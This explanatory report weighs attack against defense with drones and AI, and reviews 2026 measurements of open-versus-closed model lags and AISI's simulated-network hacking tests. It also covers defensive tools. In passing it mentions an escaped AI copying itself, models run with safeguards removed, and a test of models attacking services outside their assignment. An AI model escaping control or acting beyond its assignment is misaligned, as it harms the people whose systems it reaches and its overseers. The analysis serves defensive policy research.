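In Ukraine, the balance between attack and defense has changed in the few years since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine used small drones to make up for shortages of aircraft and infantry. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of one type alone, the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera.

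The stronger side has gained this advantage too. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, describes a race in which Ukraine leads in some areas and Russia in others. He reports that Russia has recently sent almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night. Small groups have also learned to use drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a rise from 5 drone attacks by Mexican cartels in 2020 to 233 in 2022. That rise began before the invasion, so the war in Ukraine can't be its only cause.

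On the ground, drones have made it very dangerous to attack in large numbers. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) attributes 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline zone to drones. Drone pilots see troops gathering and usually strike them before they meet the enemy's ground forces, so Russia has largely replaced big formations with groups of a handful of soldiers who try to slip through. Ukraine's defense minister claims that Russia loses about 200 personnel for each square kilometer it takes, according to Re: Russia.

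Cheap drones, however, help the attacker against cities, bases and power stations. When 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than building them. Russia had been using long-range drones to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses since late 2022. Tabarrok's economic mechanism eventually worked here, because Ukraine developed cheaper defenses, including drones that hunt other drones. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* (2026) dates the rapid rise of these interceptor drones to January 2026 and credits them with significantly reducing Russia's advantage. Ukraine also hangs nets over supply roads and guides some drones through fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming can't disrupt.

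Most analyses from 2026 agree that drones currently favor the side holding ground, but few expect this to last indefinitely. Zagorodnyuk thinks the present phase favors defense or "area denial" (making an area too dangerous to enter), but warns that this may change. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* describes large-scale movement as "extremely difficult, but not impossible." According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine, Russia set stage for climax of Battle of Donbas* (2026), Russia's net gains have been close to zero this year and a large armored assault failed in the summer, while Ukraine counterattacked successfully twice.

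Some signs point to a turn back toward attack. Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles in five days in February, and see a "narrow but real window" for further gains while Russia lacks good countermeasures. The Hoover Institution (2026) reports that Ukraine increasingly uses ground robots to take territory as well as defend it. A brigade can buy 77 of them for the price of one conventional armored infantry vehicle. But Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) leaves open whether either army can turn drone superiority into sustained advances, since attacks so far have tended to stall after about ten kilometers, when reserves arrive.

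### How much time defenders have had

Ukraine's experience supports Tabarrok's claim that people adapt. Some units change their drone designs within weeks or even days. Still, more than three years passed between Russia's first waves of long-range drones and the time when Ukraine's use of cheap interceptors grew rapidly. Ukraine survived the delay because no single wave could defeat it and because Russia had to build every drone in a factory.

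A general AI attacking through computer networks might not leave defenders that much time. Once it has been trained, its owner can copy it onto as many machines as he can get, and an escaped system might copy itself. If defenders block its first attempt, it could also change its method or move from computer security to biology. Defenders can copy their own AI just as easily, and they may already have more computers. That would help them most in defending software, and least where they need factories, vaccinations or new laws.

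The closest precedents are pathogens, which multiply without factories but can't plan, and armies, which can plan but need years to raise and train new soldiers. Defenders have often had enough time to respond to each, but no past conflict shows how much time they would have against an attacker that can both multiply and plan.

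## Measurements of the lead held by large developers

How much time defenders would have against a dangerous general AI depends partly on who gets the technology first. If the largest developers are years ahead of small actors, they can use that time to repair software, design medical countermeasures or at least warn people. With a lead of a few weeks, they can do very little. Nobody can measure this lead for general AI, but several groups have measured it for existing models by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

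### The lag on present models

The most detailed estimate for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest require more than ten years' experience in security. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

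AISI then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. This gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

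Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines results from many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The difference is 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

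Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to measure hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best closed models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours, and open models were 5.7 months behind. The length of task that models can complete at that success rate has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models follow the same trend, they succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about an hour and a half.

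That difference looks small next to the gain Lyptus measured from letting a model process more text per task. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens (pieces of text) per task to ten million, the three hours became ten and a half, a gain of about ten months at the measured rate of progress. An attacker willing to pay for longer runs might therefore make up for an older model, although Lyptus tested a closed model and an open one may benefit less.

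The lag was once longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

### One model, several lags

The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the lag of an open model as the time since any closed model first scored at least as high. Even with a clear definition, the answer depends on the test. These are four results for GLM-5.2:

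| Test | Closed model that did about as well | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index from the firm Artificial Analysis, used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Overall assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

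Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both newer than any model in the table. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote and that no model had seen in training.

All these figures also measure past progress. A lag of four months in June 2026 means that an open model had matched the leading models of February. We can't infer from it when one would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April and was much better at hacking than any earlier model. AISI warns against assuming that open models will repeat that jump after the usual lag, and Epoch AI wrote after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, another large jump, that no open model had reached this level.

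*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly below the latest closed models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By this measure, the open model was about three months behind in completing the attack at all, but doing so reliably takes longer. By December, closed models had improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a better-protected network on every completed run.

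### The Vals tests

In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals compared an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners. In one simulation, the model had to enter a company's network through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach a second. OpenAI's model achieved about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, which summarized an article in WIRED.

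In the longer, two-company attack, the closed OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek achieved 21. If the overall percentages are simple averages of the two settings, DeepSeek was slightly ahead in the easier one, with about 78% against 75%, and the OpenAI model's overall advantage came entirely from the two-company attack.

An attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with OpenAI's model. The extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek failed through bad luck, not if the ten missing objectives were beyond its ability. Defenders can use the cheap model too, as the head of Vals points out. The tests cover only two settings, so they are weak evidence about hacking in general. They also can't show how far ahead OpenAI is, because developers may have better models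 they haven't released. The same is true of every lag in this section, since each is measured from a release and the developer had the model before then.

The lag also depends on a few companies choosing to publish their weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without weights and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their models. If this continues, the lag could grow quickly, though nobody can recall the weights that are already public.

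### What better algorithms do for each side

If large companies stopped publishing weights, small actors would have to wait until they could afford to train their own models. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown modeled this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so each dollar buys more capability every year. They distinguish an "access effect", in which more actors can afford to reach a given capability, from a "performance effect", in which every developer, including those with the biggest budgets, gets more capability from the same budget. Small actors therefore eventually reach today's best capability, but by then the large developers have more capable models.

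Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a small actor can afford 10^24 FLOP, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. It has to wait until algorithms are 500 times more efficient before it can train an equally good model. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

ln(500) / ln(g)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years |
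| 16 times | 2.2 years |

This calculation leaves out cheaper chips, which would shorten the wait. As long as both budgets stay the same, the large developer can use 500 times as much compute as the small actor, with the same algorithms. Faster progress shortens the wait without changing that ratio. But the largest budgets have grown. If the large developer also increases its compute fivefold a year, as frontier developers have since 2020, it will have about 4.5 million times the small actor's compute after 5.7 years.

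Epoch AI's data suggest that the real wait can be much shorter than in the table. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 147.4 that Grok 4 scored in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, about a ninetieth of the compute used for Grok 4. Moonshot matched Grok 4 in less than seven months, but this would have taken about four years if the compute needed fell threefold each year.

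Efficiency can't have improved that much in seven months. Just over two weeks after Grok 4 came out, Alibaba released an open model that had used about a hundredth of the compute and scored less than two points lower, a difference well within the uncertainty of the index. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which it labels speculative, may be too high, or xAI may have gotten unusually little from its compute. Following is also easier than leading, because a developer can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Small actors could use distillation too, so the waits in the table are better read as estimates for a group that has only published algorithms to help it.

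### A sudden cheap method

The table assumes that efficiency improves by a steady factor each year. A brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would raise it in a single jump. Suppose a new method could train a general AI with 10^24 FLOP, the central brain estimate. If the chips ran at full speed, a large developer with 100,000 H100s could do this in under three hours, while a small company with a hundred would need almost four months. With Byrnes's guess of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the small company would need a little over two days.

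The wait of 5.7 years has now disappeared, leaving at most four months, plus however long the method stays secret. If the discoverers publish it, as AI researchers often do, everyone starts on the same day. If a large developer finds it and keeps it secret, the lead lasts until an employee leaves, a hacker steals the code, or somebody else has the same idea. A very simple method would be hard to keep secret because one person could memorize it. If a small group discovers the method, the large developers would have no lead until they found out.

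The outcome is milder if the method is inefficient at first. Suppose its first version needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so that only the largest developers can use it. They would then have a lead until someone made it 500 times more efficient. New methods can often be improved easily, and general AI would speed up the search for improvements, so a threefold yearly gain may be too low an estimate. At a hundredfold gain per year, the lead would last about sixteen months. One of Byrnes's critics also expects a gap of more than a year, but the sixteen-month figure is still a guess.

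### What remains of the lead when training is cheap

Even if anyone can train a general AI, large developers can run more copies of one. At 10^15 operations per second per copy, a developer with 100,000 H100s could run 100,000 copies at once, while a small company with 100 H100s could run 100. The extra copies help a lot with work that can be divided, such as reading millions of lines of code, but much less with physical work such as growing cells.

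Many small groups could also hold the lead in running copies collectively. If ten thousand groups have ten chips each, together they own 100,000, as many as the large developer, while the ten hostile groups own 100. But the majority would have to work together, and nobody has shown that it would.

A large developer can also run more experiments. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 500 training runs of 10^24 FLOP, so the developer can try many variants, discard the ones that behave badly and keep the best. A group with only enough compute for a single run has to use whatever system it produces, which makes accidents more likely among small actors. The large developer also gets an earlier warning, because it can test what a new system can do before anyone else has one, though outsiders benefit only if the developer tells them what it finds.

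Private data is probably the slowest part of the lead to spread. A company that runs a closed service can see how people try to misuse it, and partners may let its models examine software that isn't public. A small actor that knows the algorithm still has neither kind of data. AISI points out that when a model's weights are open, even the original developer can't see what users do with it.

### When a lead stops helping

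If an attack requires only a certain level of capability, large developers don't prevent it just by being far above that level. Suppose that five years from now, small actors can design a dangerous pathogen and large developers have far more capable systems. That lead would protect people only if someone had already used it to develop better air filters, vaccines or disease surveillance.

The lead held by large developers may already offer little protection against some kinds of hacking. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on a set of long attack scenarios from the security firm Irregular. Closed models began to solve some early in 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 has since solved some too. GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out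 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, but it could threaten a company whose network resembles one of the three scenarios it completed.

A lead also loses value if extra capability brings less and less benefit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the firm A Security in which each model searched websites with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek's model found 13 (93%), while GLM-5.3 and the best closed model in the test each found 12 (86%). Open models may have caught up in this skill, but the test included no Anthropic models, and even a much better model could have found only one more flaw than DeepSeek's.

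Flattening returns are bad for a defense that has to outthink the attacker, for example by recognizing a hostile system that tries to look harmless. They don't hurt defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, where the attacker has nothing left to exploit once both sides find every flaw, regardless of who is ahead.

### Adaptation buffers and the people who are delayed

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that dangerous capabilities will spread, because the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling, and that trying to prevent this permanently would be unrealistic and authoritarian. But she sees the first appearance of a capability as notice that it will soon be widely available. She calls the lag between the two an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. AISI likewise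 describes its 4 to 7 months as preparation time.

A buffer helps only if defenders get the capability during it and finish their work in time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this into a formula. A developer gives a new model to selected defenders and releases it to everyone after τ years. The defenders need a random time to put protection in place, and finish at an average rate of μ per year. Meanwhile, well-resourced adversaries such as states and large criminal groups look for an equivalent model, which they might build, steal or distill, and they obtain one at rate λ. The chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries have an equivalent and before the public release is

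μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey uses illustrative values of μ = 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average, and λ = 0.95, which means adversaries take almost thirteen. The table below shows the chances the formula gives when τ is set to the lag measured by AISI. The last column is for slower defenders, who take two years on average.

| Time until everyone has the model | Defenders who take five months | Defenders who take two years |
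|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks (Z.ai's delay) | 9% | 2% |
| 4 months | 50% | 13% |
| 7 months | 63% | 20% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |

Slow defenders gain less from a longer buffer than from working faster. Extending the buffer from four months to a year raises their chance from 13% to 26%, while working as fast as the other defenders would raise it to 50%. A software company that can update its product centrally might be in the middle column. Hospitals with old equipment and anyone who has to manufacture a vaccine are more likely to be in the last one.

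Commey also asks whether withholding a model helps. Withholding delays only people who have no other way to get an equivalent, and these may be mostly defenders. With his values, even if the developer never releases the model, well-resourced adversaries have a 61% chance of obtaining an equivalent within a year. Ordinary defenders, who take an average of 17 months to obtain one, have a 50% chance. Immediate release would therefore increase the defenders' chance of having such a model within a year more than it would increase these adversaries' chance. But it would help opportunistic attackers most, since they have almost no chance of getting such a model otherwise.

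The best policy depends on how much harm opportunists do, how well defenders use a release and how bad it is that nobody can take the weights back. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release of the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations, not probabilities. When he allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent control rose to 32%, almost the same share as release with safeguards. His numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of the most important ones, which are how fast each group finds an equivalent and how fast defenders finish their work.

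If general AI becomes cheap to train, though, λ would become very large, because a hostile group that can train its own system for a few hundred thousand dollars doesn't have to wait for anyone to publish weights. Commey proves that the best period of early access then shrinks toward zero, because the defenders would almost never finish first.

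## Controlled tests in computer security

Without a head start, defenders would face attackers with the same tools, so it matters how much AI helps each side. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer networks and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI might strengthen or weaken each. It doesn't reach an overall verdict because, according to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, attackers and defenders have too many different goals for there to be a single answer.

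Some of the eighteen arguments cannot be tested in a laboratory, such as that attackers risk retaliation or that defenders have more bureaucracy. Five can be tested at least in part, and four of these favor defenders. Defenders design the network, so they can leave out risky connections and weak software. An attacker usually has to get past several layers of protection, and a mistake at any of them can reveal the attack. Attacks take time, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. Defenders can also monitor almost anything that happens on their own machines. The fifth argument, that defense requires reliability, favors attackers. For example, a repair has to close a flaw without breaking the program for its users, while an attacker can often fail and try again.

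Lohn thinks AI could shift most of these toward either attack or defense. Defenders gain if AI speeds up detecting and removing intruders more than it speeds up the intruders, and they lose otherwise. Expert AI could help a small clinic secure its network as well as a large company does. But according to what Lohn calls common wisdom, the best attackers can get in anywhere with enough time, so expert AI on both sides might still favor attack. He thinks defenders could avoid this if they find and fix most of the flaws, which is the late advantage of defense in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

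### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's 32-step test, "The Last Ones," simulates a break-in at a small, weakly defended company. AISI built it because tests of single skills don't show whether a model can carry out dozens of steps across many machines. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tests of single skills, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower," AISI's test on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

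Ten attempts are a small sample. If both versions of Mythos had a true success rate of 45%, the second would still beat the first by three or more successes about one time in eight. The difference may also reflect less progress than it appears to. If all 32 steps are equally hard, raising the completion rate from 30% to 60% would require raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4%.

*Security Jujitsu*, a blog post that discusses AISI's paper on the early networks, points out that those networks had no active defenders. With even a 5% chance of being caught at each of the 32 steps, a model that never made a mistake would complete all of them only 19% of the time. Without defenders, the attacker loses only computing time when an attempt fails and can try again. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

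AISI's researchers also considered a skilled person working with AI a more relevant threat than AI alone, according to the same post. The tests left out people on both sides, and it isn't obvious which side they would have helped more.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the network simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate domains for offices, management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. It asked each model to take control of the research domain and let it choose the method.

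| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Even at the median speed, an attack that began at 5 p.m. on a Friday would be over by 8:30 a.m. on Saturday. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. In 2025, Lohn still described AI as often too unreliable to work fully autonomously.

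AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Under that framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy resembles the second criterion, but takes place in a simulation.

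The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the operating system's protections, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could break in from outside.

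In other ways, Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than many real targets, because it had no old equipment and no employees who might fall for a trick. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it may be more secure than many working networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely," that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but he doesn't think the test proves they can reliably break into any well-protected network.

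*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a more cautious result. The model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but had no success against "fully hardened" ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since the two organizations may distinguish hardened from fully hardened targets differently. Lohn's argument that defenders choose the terrain could be consistent with both results, but a good design was not enough to protect Zero Energy.

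### Tests of defense

The largest public contest for defensive AI was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA concluded in 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the organizers planted flaws in programs totaling 54 million lines of code. The systems found 77% of these flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found.

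Those figures fall far short of the 99% that made a program fairly safe in the earlier model with ten flaws, though they would be impressive for a human team. Suppose an attacker independently finds each flaw with the same 77% probability. If the defender patches 61% of the flaws, the attacker has a 97% chance of finding at least one that remains unpatched. If the defender patches every flaw it finds, that chance falls only to 86%. Both chances would be lower if the two sides tended to find the same flaws.

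The contest also used deliberately planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than ordinary mistakes. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for approved security teams, on real software. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), the model found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, although Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already used several generations of leading models to make it safer. Firefox users benefit from the repairs, but the earlier models had missed at least these 81 flaws, so defenders can't conclude that no flaws remain just because the current model has stopped finding them.

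ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) lists OpenAI's published scores, which mostly measure how well models find and exploit flaws. In a new test of website security, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra. In ExploitGym, where a model has to exploit a given flaw in a remote target, it scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and turned 948 of them into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same testing system. OpenAI also sent software maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested patches, but ETV Bharat does not report how many of the patches were correct.

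OpenAI reports that in a test designed to draw the models into attacking a service outside their assignment, GPT-6 Cyber did not do so 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. That is about one violation per thousand such situations, down from about 55. The result matters for defenders who want to let such a model work unsupervised.

Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test version of AISI's own research platform for unsafe settings, and they found and fixed several real problems. This shows that the models are useful to skilled defenders, but nobody knows how many problems the search missed, because AISI had not planted them and had no complete list.

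### Which skills have improved most

Comparing two models on the same test is the best way to see where AI has improved, but such comparisons are rare for defensive work. The scores below come from different tests, so only the change within each row is very informative.

| Skill | Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | OpenAI's website test | 32% (GPT-6 Astra) | 40.3% (GPT-6 Cyber) |
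| Exploiting flaws | ExploitGym | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Cyber) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| Exploiting flaws | Linux flaws turned into attacks | 166 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 948 (GPT-6 Cyber) |
| Patching flaws | AI Cyber Challenge | – | 61% of planted flaws |
| Detecting intruders | Simbian's benchmark | – | 46% of evidence (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Avoiding detection | Irregular's tests | 51% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 52% (GPT-6 Astra) |

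Models have improved most at exploiting vulnerabilities, but AISI also sees rapid progress in hacking tasks generally. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the tasks models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

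High scores on old flaws can exaggerate this progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, but only 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of the published results by the company noze. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, 39% is probably a better guide to how it would perform against software that defenders keep up to date.

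A model that is better at exploiting flaws isn't always more useful for defense. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting flaws but did worse when it had to search a program, demonstrate a flaw and write a good report about it. OpenAI attributed the worse result partly to Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports. Detail matters here because a maintainer who can't understand a report will take longer to repair the flaw.

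Patching gets less attention in tests, even though it may now limit defenders most. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. If that is right, an AI that finds twice as many flaws may mostly lengthen the list of repairs, as in Cosandal and colleagues' model. A patch is also harder to grade than an attack, which either works or doesn't, because a patch that stops the known attack might still break something the graders never checked.

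Detecting intruders is the skill these tests measure least. The security company Simbian gave 11 models realistic records of network activity and asked them to find signs of an attack. Security Today (2026) reports that none passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding an average of 46% of the evidence in each category of attacker behavior, ranging from 25% to 63% across categories. Simbian explains that attackers have a clear "win state," such as full control of a machine, while defenders don't. This may also help explain why models have improved so quickly at exploiting vulnerabilities, since developers can train a model on any task that a program can score automatically.

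Defenders don't need all the evidence to detect an attack, so the 46% is less of a weakness than it seems. If an attack leaves five independent traces and the model has a 46% chance of noticing each, it misses all five less than 5% of the time. But false alarms could cancel this advantage. If a model flags thousands of harmless events every day, the real trace will be hard to find among them, so its catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. Simbian has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells defensive products. Newer models may also do much better than the ones it tested in April 2026.

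### What a live defender would change

Zero Energy's protection software could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Haigh warns that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The closest measurement of this is Irregular's test of avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, though it was much better at exploiting flaws.

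Both Astra models have a perfect record on Zero Energy, but they would probably not do equally well against defenders who respond. If defenders are equally likely to discover the intruder at any moment and take an average of T hours to do so, an attack that needs L hours has a chance of e^(−L/T) of finishing before being discovered. The table uses the two models' median times for L and invented values of T.

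| Average time to discovery | GPT-6 Astra (42.6 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra (15.4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Less than 0.01% | 2% |
| 1 day | 17% | 53% |
| 1 week | 78% | 91% |

Defenders can also slow the attack. Lohn suggests they could delay suspicious actions, for example by requiring a person to approve large file transfers. If such delays doubled the time GPT-6.2 Astra needs, its chance of success against defenders who take a day would fall from 53% to 28%. Honest users would wait longer too, so a company would have to decide how much delay it could tolerate.

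An attacker who expects all this will behave differently. Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid raising suspicion, which would increase both L and T. They could also try to deceive the defenders' AI, and in the past, more capable AI systems have offered more ways to deceive them. But the best models need far more computing power than an intruder can use unnoticed on a victim's machine, so an attacker has to run such a model elsewhere, and defenders might spot the traffic to and from it.

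All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs were against the same network. A real company that discovered the first break-in could have closed the route the attacker used, and the attacker would have had to find another. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to start some runs from outside. To find out which side wins when both adapt, AISI would also have to let defenders rebuild the network between runs and let attackers learn from the runs in which they were caught.

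## Field data from computer security in 2026

In AISI's tests, nobody repaired the network between attacks. Software companies repair their products all the time, and in 2026 some of them could do it with a better AI model than attackers had. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American organizations early access to Mythos Preview so they could search for flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) followed these organizations for six months to see whether they found more flaws, how fast they repaired them and whether attackers had less success. In October, a run of critical flaws that people in the industry named "Black October" tested a much wider group of defenders.

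### Firms with and without Mythos

When someone makes a software flaw public, it normally gets a number in an international list, which also records the date and the company whose product it affects. Mosk counted the flaws each company added to this list every month from October 2025 to September 2026, and also used two catalogs of flaws that attackers have exploited.

A count before and after April would not be enough, because other AI models also improved that year. Mosk therefore compared 13 Glasswing members, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms such as Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from all its models. He estimated this equation:

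log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect everyone. β then measures the extra growth at firms with access. In an invented example, a Glasswing firm goes from 30 flaws a month to 72 (2.4 times as many), while Chinese firms go from 5 to 6 (1.2 times as many). The remaining factor of two is the estimated effect of Mythos.

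This comparison works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos. Mosk tested that assumption by pretending the launch had happened a year earlier, and found almost no difference between the groups. He also looked for signs that China had tightened its disclosure rules in 2026, which would have lowered the Chinese numbers and made the effect look larger than it was. He found none, though he can't rule out that the authorities withheld flaws from every public database.

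His main estimate is β = 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. At the earlier average of 29 flaws a month, this is about 36 more per firm. With only 13 firms, the uncertainty is large, and a cautious 95% confidence interval runs from a 40% increase to a 240% increase.

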